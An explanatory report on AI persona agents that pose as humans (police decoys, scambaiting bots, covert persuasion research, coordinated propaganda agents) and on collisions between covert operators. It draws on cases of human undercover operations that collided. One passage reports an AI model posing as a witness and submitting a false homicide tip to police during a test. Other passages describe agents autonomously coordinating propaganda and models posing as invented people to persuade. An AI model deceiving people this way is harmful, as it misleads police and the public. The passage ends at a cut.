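# Preventing harmful encounters between AI agents that operate under false identities

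## AI agents with false identities and who deploys them

A persona agent is an AI system that interacts with others under a false identity, usually a human one. Police forces use persona agents to talk to suspects, fraud fighters use them to keep scammers busy, researchers use them to study people who do not know they are being studied, and propagandists use them to fake public support. A persona agent's operator is the person or organisation that deploys it and is responsible for it. Operators hide their agents from the public and usually from one another, so one operator's agent can encounter another's and treat it as a real suspect, victim or supporter.

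Many persona agents are decoys that imitate a victim, buyer, seller or sympathiser to draw out a target. A collision is an encounter in which covert operations obstruct, target or mislead each other without their operators realising it. Deconfliction means checking operations against one another to find overlaps and resolve them before they cause harm.

With a persona agent, the AI system composes the conversation, even if a human reads each message before it goes out. The definition excludes software that only helps a human pose as someone else. For example, *Conn. Police Use AI to Appear Younger in Online Predator Investigations* (2026) describes undercover officers in Connecticut who use AI to look younger when they pose as minors online.

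### How a persona keeps up a conversation for weeks

A persona that can talk to a stranger for weeks needs a language model, a written character, an account and a memory. The language model, a program of the kind behind ChatGPT, writes each reply from the text it receives. By itself it retains nothing between replies, so the surrounding software has to send it the character description and earlier messages each time. The character is a list of facts and habits (name, age, job, family, moods, opinions) that keeps the answers consistent. The account, with a profile picture and a history of posts, lets people find the character. The memory stores earlier messages so that new replies stay consistent with remarks made weeks before.

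*Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, CHATTERBOX, built at the University of California San Diego to collect transcripts of "pig butchering", a fraud in which the swindler cultivates a friendship or romance before steering the victim into a fake investment. Each of the system's 37 characters has fixed biographical details and rules for conduct, such as being lonely, trusting and slow to open up. The software reposts and likes other people's posts to make the accounts look actively used, sends computer-generated selfies on request, and keeps the context when a conversation moves to another platform.

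In one of their examples, a scammer and the persona, a 53-year-old software engineer, talked for 28 days. The scammer greeted the persona on the social network Truth Social and after five days asked to move to another messenger. They chatted daily about meals and exercise, then bitcoin came up, and on the twelfth day the scammer pressed the persona to install a trading app. The persona stalled. When the researchers ended the conversation, the scammer was claiming to be very worried about the persona. Humans oversaw this pilot version, so the example doesn't prove that an unattended agent would last as long.

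### Police decoys

The best-documented police product is Overwatch, from the New York company Massive Blue. Most public knowledge of it comes from 404 Media's *This ‘College Protester’ Isn’t Real. It’s an AI-Powered Undercover Bot for Cops*, an April 2025 investigation based on internal documents, contracts and messages obtained through public records requests. Police departments near the US-Mexico border were paying hundreds of thousands of dollars for personas to gather intelligence on suspected traffickers, but also on "college protesters" and political activists. The software scans social media and other open channels for possible suspects and then engages them through a persona, according to Criminal Legal News' *AI Honeypots*.

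The personas have their own social media accounts and AI-generated profile pictures. Malwarebytes' *The AI chatbot cop squad is here* (2025) describes "Heidi", a lonely, divorced 36-year-old activist, and "Jason", a shy bilingual teenager who likes anime and hiking. Other personas in the catalogue include escorts, money launderers, a pimp and a protest recruiter.

Pinal County, Arizona, signed a $360,000 contract for round-the-clock monitoring of online platforms and up to 50 personas across three categories of investigation. The opinion site Liberty Nation, which cites the magazine Wired for these terms, also says the state's Department of Public Safety paid with a grant to fight human trafficking. Criminal Legal News puts the county's spending at nearly $500,000.

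It is unclear what the county got for its money. 404 Media knew of no arrests as of summer 2024, and Pinal County's sheriff had none to show after six months of use, although the office was following a lead in an arson case. Malwarebytes repeated in May 2025 that Overwatch had reportedly led to no arrests. These statements rely on the same investigation, and Massive Blue declined to say how many arrests there had been. They cover the product's early period and do not show how it has performed since.

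Police used false identities online before they had AI personas. The Marshall Project's *How AI-Powered Police Forces Watch Your Every Move* (2025) describes a Facebook account that the Memphis Police Department ran for a fictional protester called "Bob Smith" to connect with local activists. An officer can maintain only a limited number of such accounts, and a language model removes most of that limit. AI personas were still on sale in August 2026, when KUAR's *AI online personas for cops spark First Amendment issues* (2026) covered a company offering them to police departments across the United States.

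### Bots that occupy fraudsters

Scambaiters pose as gullible victims to waste fraudsters' time or to extract useful information, above all the numbers of mule accounts, which fraudsters use to move stolen money. Scambaiting began as a hobby and is now partly automated. *Send to which account?* (2025) evaluates a large email deployment in which ChatGPT drafts a scambaiter's replies, a person can approve them, and a gateway sends them to the scammer.

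Hobbyists are also moving toward automation, though more slowly. The scambaiters interviewed for *Beyond the Prank* (2026), who specialise in technical-support fraud, mostly used AI for props. One had a language model write a speech for a fake eightieth birthday. About half knew of experiments with fully automatic conversation, and one dreamed of constantly keeping 30 bots on the line to a call centre with 30 staff.

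Fraudsters deploy persona agents too. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift among scammers from automatically written messages to agents that conduct the whole conversation. A baiting agent may therefore be talking to a scammer's agent, whose operator is also trying to work out which of its contacts are real people.

### Covert research

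In the most widely discussed case, researchers at the University of Zurich tested how persuasive language models were on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. From late 2024 into early 2025, the researchers' accounts posted more than 1,700 comments written by the models. Some were written as if by invented people with a personal stake in the argument, including a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement. The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment only afterwards. The moderators made it public in April 2025, and after protests the researchers decided not to publish. Anyone who collected the forum's debates from those months as a sample of human opinion may also have collected the invented people's comments.

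Other researchers use personas to contact suspected offenders. In *The Imitation Game*, Yao, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied sellers of illicit video sex chats on Telegram. Their system, LURE, searched for channels, used a language model to judge from their messages whether they sold such chats, and then wrote to the likely sellers, posing as a curious customer. It identified 120 suspected sellers and contacted 53 of them across 98 groups; 30 disclosed at least one means of payment. The team read every message before sending it, which protected the recipients but limited the size of the study.

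### Influence campaigns

A propagandist's personas pose as supporters and work in groups. A team at the University of Southern California tested whether such a group needs human direction. *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026) describes a simulated social network resembling X, with 50 AI agents. Ten were to promote a fictitious candidate and spread a hashtag, while the other 40 played ordinary users. In one condition, the ten campaign agents knew only the goal. In another, they also knew who their teammates were, and in a further one, they held regular strategy sessions and voted on a plan.

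Agents that knew only who their teammates were amplified one another's posts, settled on the same talking points and reused what had worked, nearly as strongly as agents that planned together. The result held in a larger network of 500 agents. However, the laboratory experiment covered a single campaign on an artificial network, with no human audience and no rival campaign. Knowing who was on their side made cooperation easy for these agents, and covert operators withhold that information from each other, so the result suggests that agents run by different operators may find it harder to cooperate.

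### Why encounters multiply

The number of possible encounters grows much faster than the number of operators. If five operators run four personas each, the 20 personas form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs. In 30 of these pairs, both personas belong to the same operator, who can tell them apart. In the other 160, they belong to different operators. In general, *n* operators with *k* personas each produce *k*² × *n*(*n* − 1)/2 cross-operator pairs, so the count grows roughly with the square of both *n* and *k*.

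| Operators | Personas each | All personas | All pairs | Pairs within one operator | Pairs across operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 28 | 12 | 16 |
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 190 | 30 | 160 |
| 10 | 4 | 40 | 780 | 60 | 720 |
| 10 | 50 | 500 | 124,750 | 12,250 | 112,500 |

Doubling the number of operators from five to ten multiplies the cross-operator pairs by four and a half. The last row assumes ten operators, each with the maximum number of personas in Pinal County's contract. Each pair is only a possible encounter, and most personas in the table would never meet if they were scattered at random across languages and platforms.

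Operators place decoys where other investigators search, and design them to imitate the behaviour those investigators look for. Suppose a group of forums has 10,000 accounts, of which 20 are decoys. An investigator who picks an account at random has a 1 in 500 chance of picking a decoy. If the investigator instead uses a filter, it might flag 1 per cent of the ordinary accounts, about 100, and half of the decoys, because their makers wrote them to look suspicious or vulnerable. Of the roughly 110 flagged accounts, 10 are decoys, so the chance of picking one rises to 1 in 11, about 45 times as high. A better filter or a more convincing decoy would raise it further.

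The systems described above have this property. LURE chose its channels by the wording of their messages, and a police decoy advertising on the same channels would have to use the same wording. Overwatch's catalogue includes personas for both sides of several transactions, such as a pimp and an escort, or a protester and a recruiter of protesters. If two departments each bought half of the personas, those personas could end up pursuing each other. This problem has already arisen in human-run operations. German intelligence services have had to coordinate their false extremist accounts to avoid targeting their own side.

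Two agents can meet only if at least one of them initiates contact, which limits the problem. LURE and Overwatch use agents that do this. CHATTERBOX's personas wait for strangers to contact them, so two such personas would never meet.

Fraud fighters also have a motive to deploy as many agents as possible. In simulations by Satyam and colleagues, fraud becomes unprofitable once baiting agents make up a large enough share of the targets scammers contact. Yao and colleagues likewise envisage language models spread across illicit platforms to occupy criminals' attention. If several organisations do this separately, each one's agents make it harder for the others to find real criminals.

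### Collisions, deception spirals and duplicated effort

In a collision, the people running the operations damage each other's work without knowing it. One police department's decoy, posing as a pimp, might attract another department's decoy, posing as a runaway teenager. Each department would then file the other decoy's false statements as evidence, and a single false message can be enough to make a department demand account records or send officers to a meeting.

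In a deception spiral, each side's false signals lead the other to deceive further or commit more effort. For example, two baiting bots might each mistake the other for a swindler. Each would feign interest to keep the conversation alive and take the other's feigned interest as a sign of progress, though neither would ever name a bank account. The exchange could last for weeks, because software that can sustain a conversation with a scammer for 28 days can do the same with another bot.

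Operators can duplicate effort even if their personas never make contact. When two operators unknowingly pursue the same target, each spends resources collecting the same information. The target may also grow wary after meeting two similar strangers in one week. The duplication becomes a collision if one operator makes an arrest that ruins the other's case.

### The public evidence

No public source documents a confirmed encounter between persona agents run by different operators. Liberty Nation asked in 2025 how police would know that their bots were not surveilling other bots, and nobody has publicly answered. In November 2026, Satyam and colleagues still called the contest between scamming agents and baiting agents largely unexplored. They built a mathematical model of it and ran simulations. The model's structure comes partly from a real scambaiting deployment, but the encounters between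 agents are simulated.

Yao and colleagues came closer to observing such an encounter in the field. In one of their cases, LURE's persona dealt first with an account labelled as a bot and then with a counterpart that may have been a person or another language model. At most, a researcher's agent met a seller's agent, which is the kind of encounter the researchers were looking for.

An AI agent can also pose as a person when nobody intended a covert operation and no second agent is involved. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, was taking a test in which it had to make up and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model submitted a tip. It posed as someone with knowledge of the killing, according to *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police*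 (2026). Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam in the site's records and never reached the police. The police did not know about it until Anthropic told them nearly twelve weeks later.

That delay suggests one reason why the record is so empty. A collision that neither side detects looks like an ordinary conversation with a suspect, and an operator that does detect one has little reason to announce it. Outsiders can seldom check. Pinal County rejected the journalist Koebler's request under Arizona's public records law, *Massive Blue (Pinal County)*, for its instructions and presentations on Overwatch. AI companies do not usually look for the problem in advance either. An essay from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) notes that safety testing concentrates on individual models and that no framework requires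 or enables laboratories to test how their agents interact with those of other laboratories.

Collisions may also be rare so far. The research deployments were small, and in several of them people read the messages and could have noticed an odd counterpart. Both explanations are consistent with the lack of reported collisions, and there is too little public evidence to tell them apart. Covert operations run by human officers are better documented.

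## Undercover operations that collided

Human officers or informants kept up the false identities in most of the operations in this section, and simple programs did so in the Storm botnet. None of the operations used AI agents, but these operations are the best available evidence of what happens when covert operators cannot recognise one another.

### Two police precincts in Detroit

In November 2017, two undercover officers from Detroit's 12th Precinct posed as drug dealers on a city street, planning to arrest anyone who tried to buy and to seize the buyers' cars. Officers from the neighbouring 11th Precinct took them for real dealers and ordered them to the ground at gunpoint. According to Police Magazine's *Undercover Officers from 2 Detroit Precincts Fight Each Other During Raid* (2017), the rest of the 12th Precinct's team then arrived and a raid on a drug house began, during which officers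 from the two precincts threw punches and drew guns on each other.

The 11th Precinct's officers did not know that the dealers were police, and the 12th Precinct's officers apparently did not know that colleagues were on their way. Nobody was shot, but Police Chief James Craig said officers could have been. The department put two officers on restricted duty, reassigned a supervisor and opened an investigation that it expected to pass to prosecutors.

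The street was in the 11th Precinct's territory, near the boundary, and Craig said the 12th Precinct's managers should have told the 11th what they were planning. Either a phone call or event deconfliction, which compares the time and place of planned operations, would have revealed that two police teams were heading for the same block.

### A jihadist forum run by the CIA and the Saudis

The CIA and the Saudi government secretly set up an online forum for jihadists to identify attackers and collect information. The forum helped the Saudis arrest some extremists before they could strike, but US military computer specialists destroyed it in 2008. The *Washington Post* reported this in March 2010, and NBC News Clone's *For cyberwarriors, murky terrain* reproduces the story. The *Post* did not name the forum, but it was probably al-Hesbah, according to *Spy Forums*, a Jihadica blog post by a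 researcher who follows jihadist media.

The American agencies knew who was behind the forum, but its ordinary members did not. By early 2008, military commanders believed that extremists were using it to plan attacks on US troops in Iraq, and General Ray Odierno, the top commander there, asked for it to be shut down. A task force from the CIA, the Defense and Justice departments and other bodies debated the request. The CIA warned that the United States would lose intelligence. The National Security Agency, which specialises in electronic spying, replied that attacking the site was a legitimate defence of American soldiers. The military won the argument, and one former official explained that it is hard to push back once commanders say that soldiers are dying.

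A counterterrorism official told the *Post* that the CIA's warning had proved right, as the agencies lost intelligence, relations with friendly services suffered and the extremists moved to other sites. The attack also disrupted more than 300 servers in Saudi Arabia, Germany and Texas, which its planners had not expected. Some Saudi officials had known about the plan, but several princes were furious. This account comes largely from anonymous former officials, and the former CIA director Michael Hayden would neither confirm nor deny that the site had existed.

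The American agencies knew about each other's roles, so this was a dispute rather than a collision in the strict sense. A reader of Jihadica made the same point in a comment at the time. The task force would have learned nothing new from a register of covert websites. It had no settled rule for deciding whose operation should give way, and it even had to debate whether the attack was a traditional military activity, which would not have required briefing any committee of Congress, or a covert action, which would have.

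### Several teams on Silk Road

Silk Road was an online black market, mainly for drugs, whose operator called himself Dread Pirate Roberts. Several federal teams pursued him. Jared Der-Yeghiayan, a Homeland Security investigator in Chicago, spent more than a year undercover on the site and rose from customer to moderator, as Courthouse News reported from the trial. Carl Force of the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) was the lead undercover agent in contact with the operator, according to the National Security Archive (2019). In October 2013, agents arrested Ross Ulbricht as Dread Pirate Roberts.

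Before that, Chicago investigators had suspected that Mark Karpeles, the head of the bitcoin exchange Mt. Gox, ran Silk Road. In May 2013, Homeland Security's Baltimore office, which was also interested in Karpeles, seized more than $3 million from an account of one of his companies. Two months later, its representatives met Karpeles's lawyers, who said that their client was willing to tell the government who ran Silk Road. American Banker's *Mt. Gox Bitcoin Exchange Chief Targeted First as Silk Road's 'Dread Pirate'* describes both events. The Baltimore office therefore treated the Chicago office's suspect as a possible witness. A suspect also learns from a seizure of that size that investigators are close. It is unclear how much either office knew of the other's plans at the time.

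At the trial, the defence used the Chicago investigators' abandoned suspicion of Karpeles to argue that he was the real Dread Pirate Roberts, and questioned Der-Yeghiayan about it. Prosecutors objected in a letter, *United States v. Ross William Ulbricht*, that the agent's state of mind earlier in the investigation was not proper evidence. Judge Katherine Forrest considered the objection on 20 January 2015, before the jury came in. The transcript, in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *United States of America v. Ross William Ulbricht* (2015), records her reasoning that a defendant may blame someone else if evidence connects that person to the crime, but that an investigator's personal belief is only speculation. Prosecutors had to spend time dealing with a theory that investigators had dropped.

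Force did more direct damage. A tax investigator found a file in which Dread Pirate Roberts recorded what he learned about the government's efforts against him. In one entry, an informer called "French Maid" offered a name that Karpeles had supposedly given to law enforcement. Dread Pirate Roberts offered $100,000 in bitcoin for it. According to cryptonewz (2015), the investigator alleged that French Maid was Force. Force and Shaun Bridges, a Secret Service agent on the same case, were also accused of creating unsanctioned profiles and stealing from Silk Road's users, and both were convicted. Any colleague who came across French Maid on the site would have taken French Maid for a criminal with a source in the police.

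Target deconfliction compares the people, accounts, telephone numbers or digital wallets that different teams are investigating. A search for Karpeles or the company would have put Chicago and Baltimore in touch before the seizure, if both had entered their information. French Maid is a harder problem, because Force would not have registered a persona that he was using to extort money, and access to a list of other teams' personas would have given him more secrets to sell. A complete list of approved personas could still have helped his superiors, who would have had reason to investigate any persona that had inside knowledge but was not on the list. Years later, an audit of the FBI's dark web units found that such checks were still imperfect.

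### Informants in the leadership of the NPD

Germany's domestic intelligence service consists of a federal office and separate offices in the 16 states. These offices recruit informants, who are real members of extremist groups but secretly report to the state. In 2001, the federal government and both houses of parliament asked the Federal Constitutional Court to ban the far-right National Democratic Party (NPD). They had to show that the party wanted to undermine the democratic order, so their applications quoted what its members had said and written.

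In January 2002, the court learned that a party official whom the applications quoted repeatedly as proof of the party's views was an informant for a state office. It postponed the hearing planned for 5 February, and the names of more informants soon came out. The news agency JTA reported that federal authorities apparently had not known about the state offices' informants, and cited an estimate by *Der Spiegel* that about 20 per cent of the evidence came from informants.

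The Federal Constitutional Court ended the case on 18 March 2003. Its press release, *Discontinuation of proceedings regarding the prohibition of the National Democratic Party* (2003), puts the share of informants in the party's leadership below 15 per cent on each of the three dates examined. The party's state-level leaderships each had one or two informants on average. Intelligence officers stayed in contact with an informant in the federal leadership long after all three applications had been filed, and after the filing they also approached another member of that leadership as a possible recruit.

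Four of the seven justices who voted saw no obstacle to continuing the case, while three saw one that nobody could remove. German law requires a two-thirds majority of the court's eight-member panel, or six votes, for any decision to a party's disadvantage in such proceedings. The NPD had asked the court to stop the case, and a refusal would have counted as such a decision because it exposed the party to further hearings. Only four justices supported refusing, so the case ended.

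The three justices had two main objections. First, a party facing a ban must be able to defend itself free of state influence, and a leader who secretly works for the state has loyalties to both sides. In their view, the mere presence of such leaders weakened the party's defence, even if they never passed on its legal strategy. Second, the applications relied heavily on statements by current or former informants without disclosing this, so the court could not tell whether the statements expressed the party's own views or had been influenced by the state. The three justices thought it was too late to repair the damage and saw no acute danger that would justify continuing the case anyway.

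The four justices thought that a court should investigate such doubts before giving up. They saw no sign that the state had controlled the party's political line. A public hearing could establish which statements were tainted and how much they mattered. They accepted that a trial would be unfair if the state had spied on the defence so thoroughly that the party could not properly defend itself, but they wanted proof that this had happened, not just a risk that it had. They also wanted to weigh any unfairness against the danger the party posed.

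The judges disagreed mainly about whether a court can remove the informants' influence from evidence afterwards. The four expected that the court could use witnesses and documents to separate the party's own statements from the informants'. That is plausible for a dated speech by a known official, but the general influence of an informant who sat in meetings for years is much harder to isolate. Neither opinion is binding, because the decision was purely procedural.

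The applicants lost two years of work when the application failed, although they remained free to apply again. They could have avoided much of this loss by checking the names of everyone they quoted against the informant lists of all 17 offices before filing. Each office would have had to confirm or deny that the people quoted were its informants, whose names are among its most closely guarded secrets. The check would also have dealt only with the quotations. To meet the first objection, the offices would have had to withdraw their informants from the leadership as well.

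### German agents behind false accounts

German intelligence officers now also pose as extremists online. On 19 September 2022, the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that the intelligence offices were running hundreds of false far-right accounts and needed an agreement to avoid targeting one another.

The federal office alone had at least 100 such officers, each with up to five or six identities, according to a summary of the newspaper's report in WSWS's *German secret service operates hundreds of far-right social media profiles*. WSWS is a socialist site that supports a party under the service's observation, and its conclusion that the state organises much of the far right goes well beyond what these figures show. One officer told the newspaper that to be credible she had to make statements of her own, not just share or like other people's posts. She acknowledged that this reinforced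 other users' views.

These posts can contaminate evidence, as the NPD's informants did. If one office collects extremist statements for a report or a court case, some may come from another office's staff. In a parliamentary question, the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD) asked the federal government whether the federal office could rule out attributing posts from its own accounts to the organisations in its annual report on extremism. It also asked whether the authorities counted or removed such posts when they compiled statistics on political crime.

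In its reply, published in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Berichte über Fake-Accounts des Bundesamtes für Verfassungsschutz auf Social Media* (2022), the government said that the federal office had suitable organisational precautions against misattributing its own covert measures internally. It said only that the office designs these measures so that there is no danger of distorting statistics. It refused to say, even in a classified answer, how many fake accounts there were or how the crime statistics treated them, because extremists could use the information to change how they communicate.

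The assurance covers only mistakes that the federal office might make about its own accounts. These mistakes are the easiest to prevent because the office knows which accounts it runs. The reply does not explain how one of the 16 state offices, or a police force, would recognise a federal account. It also does not describe the precautions, so outsiders cannot judge whether they work.

Baden-Württemberg's interior ministry answered a similar question in July 2025 (Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, *Nutzung von Fake-Accounts in Chatgruppen durch das Landesamt für Verfassungsschutz Baden-Württemberg*, 2025). It confirmed that the intelligence offices continuously exchange information about the use of false accounts in social networks and chat groups. More generally, the state's office exchanges information with other security authorities, partly through two joint centres that deal with terrorism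 and extremism. The ministry declined to say whether the office had taken part in any specific agreements, because an answer could reveal how it and the other offices work. The ministry also said that the office had not created or run any groups on social networks or chat services since 2015, and that the law forbids the office to steer an extremist movement.

The ministry also defended secrecy on the grounds that the office has so few identities on small platforms favoured by extremists that even a count by platform could help someone find them. The same reasoning applies to any operator of false accounts. Other authorities were more open. Berlin's government, for example, published the number of its accounts in December 2024, according to the AfD members who had asked about it.

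These sources show that German offices saw a risk of targeting one another and that they exchange information about it. They do not specify whether the offices compare account names or only discuss general plans, or how often the offices miss an overlap. No public source describes a case in which two offices investigated each other's accounts.

Journalists do not take part in this exchange. The television programme *Frontal* exposed a chat group planning to murder the head of Saxony's government, and the authorities then revealed that they had been in the group as well. An intelligence official boasted that the police did not need the broadcaster's material because the service already had time-stamped screenshots. At a minimum, two organisations had collected evidence on the same group, and the journalists could have exposed it while the service still wanted to keep watching it.

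### Researchers who counted each other as bots

Storm was a malicious program that spread from early 2007 and turned infected computers into a botnet, a network that criminals control remotely and use to send spam. Each infected computer chose an identification number, contacted others and passed on the addresses it knew. To measure the botnet's size, security researchers could write a crawler, a program that joined the network, asked each computer for its neighbours' addresses, and then asked those neighbours for theirs until no new addresses appeared.

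Other people had the same idea, and their programs also joined the network as if they were infected computers. *The Heisenbot Uncertainty Problem*, by Kanich, Levchenko and colleagues, describes how these programs affected counts of infected computers in 2008. In one day, the researchers' crawler, Stormdrain, encountered programs from seven other parties. One in Germany flooded the network with thousands of false addresses, while one in France quietly took samples. The others were in Iran, Sweden and the United States. Stormdrain added to the confusion because it used a new random number for every message, so over time it would look like millions of infected computers.

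Counting identification numbers for a day would have given an estimate of more than 900,000 infected computers, and counting internet addresses would have given more than 300,000. The true figure was probably below 40,000. Other researchers caused only part of this error. Internet providers reassign addresses and computers go offline, and these simple methods overestimated the botnet about tenfold even without the programs that flooded it. But impostors could suddenly distort a count, as on 10 March 2008, when about 5,000 hosts with forged addresses appeared at once. A less careful crawler would have counted them all.

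The team could separate real infections from impostors because Storm's authors had made a mistake. The network allowed 2¹²⁸ identification numbers, but Storm produced them with a faulty random number generator:

*I*ᵢ₊₁ = ((*a* × *I*ᵢ + *b*) mod 2³²) mod 32,767

Here *I*ᵢ is the generator's current state, and *a* and *b* are fixed numbers. The last step keeps only the remainder after division by 32,767, so the generator has 32,767 possible states. Each starting state always produces the same identification number, so there are only 32,767 possible numbers. An outsider who picked a number at random had about a 1 in 10³⁴ chance of picking one of them. The team could therefore reject any computer with a number outside the set.

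This test also showed that judging programs by their behaviour was unreliable. In an older part of the network, which Storm shared with ordinary file-sharing programs, the test identified 35 per cent of the computers as infected. A rule based on the kind of data they published labelled 94 per cent as infected, while a rule based on searches typical of Storm found only one infected computer. The team later developed better behavioural rules, whose results came close to those of the number test. The number test worked only while the impostors did not know about the flaw.

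The researchers also disrupted one another. In late 2007, a flood of messages from addresses in China overwhelmed Stormdrain, then resumed from new addresses a few hours after the team blocked the first ones. *Storm*, an article by Enright, Voelker and colleagues from the same team, reports that they did not know whether rival researchers or criminals were behind attacks of this kind. Other programs named computers that did not exist or sent searchers round in circles. Each improvement in filtering encouraged other researchers to use stealthier methods. A joke at a security conference predicted that Storm would shrink to a handful of real bots, with a large number of researchers competing to measure them.

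A shared list of the researchers' internet addresses would have removed much of this error. Stormdrain did not hide its address, so a careful observer could exclude it. A list would not have identified criminals or researchers who wanted to stay hidden. Kanich and colleagues concluded that nothing fundamental distinguishes a real bot from a skilled enough researcher's imitation. They also noted that criminals could make some of their bots behave oddly, so that researchers would mistake those bots for colleagues' programs and not count them.

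### How common the failures are

Nobody counts collisions between undercover operations. The closest evidence comes from three reviews of US federal law enforcement, which cover all kinds of investigations, not just undercover work. They record blue-on-blue incidents, in which officers mistake one another for criminals.

In *Coordination of Investigations by Department of Justice Violent Crime Task Forces* (2007), the Justice Department's inspector general (DOJ OIG) examined records of 97,228 arrests by task forces of four agencies in fiscal years 2003 to 2005. More than one task force had reported the same arrest in 1,288 cases. After asking the agencies about these cases, the reviewers classified 520 as joint investigations and 768 as duplicates. In 332 of the duplicates, neither agency acknowledged that the other had taken part.

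Duplicates became more common as task forces spread. Over the period, the number of cities with at least two task forces rose from 20 to 84, and duplicates rose from 153 to 409 a year. Joint investigations rose more slowly, from 101 to 219.

The 768 duplicates amount to less than 1 per cent of all arrests, but the true share could be higher or lower. The records did not show cases in which one task force made an arrest while another was investigating the same person, partly because databases sometimes held only a nickname or half a name. Some of the apparent overlap was a clerical error, because the US Marshals Service, which hunts fugitives, had wrongly reported 184 arrests that other agencies had made.

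The reviewers also visited eight cities and learned of three blue-on-blue incidents. Coordination was better in four of the cities, where local prosecutors and managers had set their own rules and task forces used systems for sharing information, according to DOJ OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress*. When task forces discovered that their investigations overlapped, one usually stopped its investigation. Officers said they avoided joint work because they did not trust others with sensitive details such as informants' names, feared interference with their cases, or wanted to protect their territory.

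Two later reviews surveyed agents. *Law Enforcement Coordination* (2011), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, covered agents of the FBI, the DEA, the Marshals Service and the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives in nine cities. *A Joint Review of Law Enforcement Cooperation on the Southwest Border* (2019), by the inspectors general of the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security, covered agents of the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations (HSI) near the Mexican border.

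| | GAO | DOJ OIG and DHS OIG |
|---|---|---|
| Agents who replied | 260 of 315 (83%) | 980 of 2,948 (33%) |
| Period they were asked about | Past 5 years | Past 3 years |
| Problem reported | Disagreement over roles: 97 of 259 (37%) | Cooperation failure by the other agency: 363 of 980 (37%) |
| Agents behind the percentages below | 94 to 96 | 363 |
| Prolonged investigation | 73% | 36% |
| Wasted resources | 64% | 45% |
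| Evidence missing or insufficient | 31% | 39% |
| Blue-on-blue incident | 6% | 8% |

The identical 37 per cent is a coincidence, because the surveys covered different things. Agents who know all about each other's work can still disagree over roles. The 2019 survey was more relevant to collisions. A failure in that survey meant that the other agency had begun investigating the same target without checking, had failed to coordinate an overlapping operation or had withheld relevant information. Of 979 agents, 275 (28 per cent) reported the first kind of failure.

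The percentages in the lower half of the table describe only agents who had reported a problem. In the 2011 survey, 6 per cent means about six of the 260 people who replied. In the 2019 survey, 29 agents reported a blue-on-blue incident, about 3 per cent of everyone who replied, and several of them may have described the same event. The earlier survey asked agents to answer yes or no about each consequence, while the later one gave them a list to tick, which probably explains part of the difference in the results.

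The incidents behind these numbers resemble the cases above. In one kidnapping investigation, FBI agents did not report their operation to the deconfliction system because events were moving quickly. They mistook HSI agents at the scene for suspects and drew their weapons. In another case, the FBI raided a home that HSI had already raided in a child pornography investigation, and learned of the first raid when the residents showed them the HSI agents' business cards. The FBI paid the owner about $3,000 for the damage. Both agencies had used the same local system, but HSI kept its entries for only 24 hours, while the FBI's local practice was to keep them for at least six months.

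An overlap can also ruin a case without any confrontation. One FBI agent had arranged for border officers to send a silent alert if a target crossed the border. The officers instead stopped the target and called HSI, which carried out an interrogation. The target became frightened and stopped coming to the United States.

Neither survey can give the true rate of such failures. In 2011, the auditors could not draw a representative sample of agents because the Justice Department was reluctant to provide contact details for so many. In 2019, two thirds of the agents did not reply, so the rate among all 2,948 agents could be anywhere from 12 per cent, if none of those who did not reply had experienced a failure, to 79 per cent, if all of them had. Agents with a grievance may have been more willing to answer. Respondents were also judging the other agency's conduct, and only about half felt comfortable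 checking targets or operations with that agency.

Self-reports also miss overlaps that neither side noticed. Successful checks are just as hard to count, since an agent who calls and learns that a suspect is a colleague has no incident to record, but the 2019 survey gives some indication of them. Some 44 per cent of agents said they had shared a target with the other agency, and 29 per cent said they had been involved in overlapping operations. Of the agents who had encountered either kind of overlap, 97 per cent said they had contacted the other agency to resolve it.

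## How two deceiving agents draw each other into loops

Investigators who discover an overlap can call the other agency, but two persona agents that meet online usually have only their conversation to judge each other by. Each writes the kind of message the other's operator is looking for.

### How two decoys convince each other

Suppose a police department runs a decoy that poses as a buyer of illegal guns. (The numbers here are invented.) When a stranger gets in touch, the department assumes a 10 per cent chance that the stranger is an offender rather than an ordinary user. It watches for suggestive messages, such as an offer to skip the paperwork. Offenders send these three times as often as ordinary users.

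Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability as evidence comes in, is easiest to apply to odds. The odds that the stranger is an offender start at 1 to 9, and each suggestive message multiplies them by three. They rise to 3 to 9 (25 per cent) after the first message, 9 to 9 (50 per cent) after the second, 27 to 9 (75 per cent) after the third and 81 to 9 (90 per cent) after the fourth.

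Now suppose the stranger is another department's decoy, which poses as a seller to catch buyers. Its operator makes the same calculation about the first decoy. Both personas begin with two suggestive messages, as their character descriptions require, and both departments' estimates reach 50 per cent. At that level, each department lets its persona propose a move to a private messenger. Each department finds the other's proposal suspicious and raises its estimate to 75 per cent. The personas then discuss prices and quantities, both estimates reach 90 per cent, and both departments ask the platform for the other account's records.

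The exchange is a deception spiral because each persona's messages encourage the other to continue. The personas sent their first two messages because of their scripts, but they sent the next two because the other side had seemed promising, when both should have estimated that promise at zero.

Suspicion of an ordinary user tends to fade as the conversation continues. Suppose 60 per cent of an offender's messages are suggestive, compared with 20 per cent of an ordinary user's. Each suggestive message then triples the odds that the sender is an offender. Each harmless message halves those odds, because an ordinary user is twice as likely to send one (80 per cent against 40 per cent). An ordinary user sends about four harmless messages for every suggestive one, and those five messages together cut the odds to less than a fifth. A decoy that imitates an offender sends far fewer harmless messages,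 so the odds keep rising.

The calculation also exaggerates the evidence by treating every message as independent. A leading question can prompt a suggestive answer, and a bored user may keep playing along once a joke has started. If ordinary users who have sent one suggestive message are as likely as offenders to send more, the later messages add no evidence. The estimate should then stay at 25 per cent, but a department that tripled the odds with each message would raise it to 90 per cent.

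### Why a good decoy limits certainty

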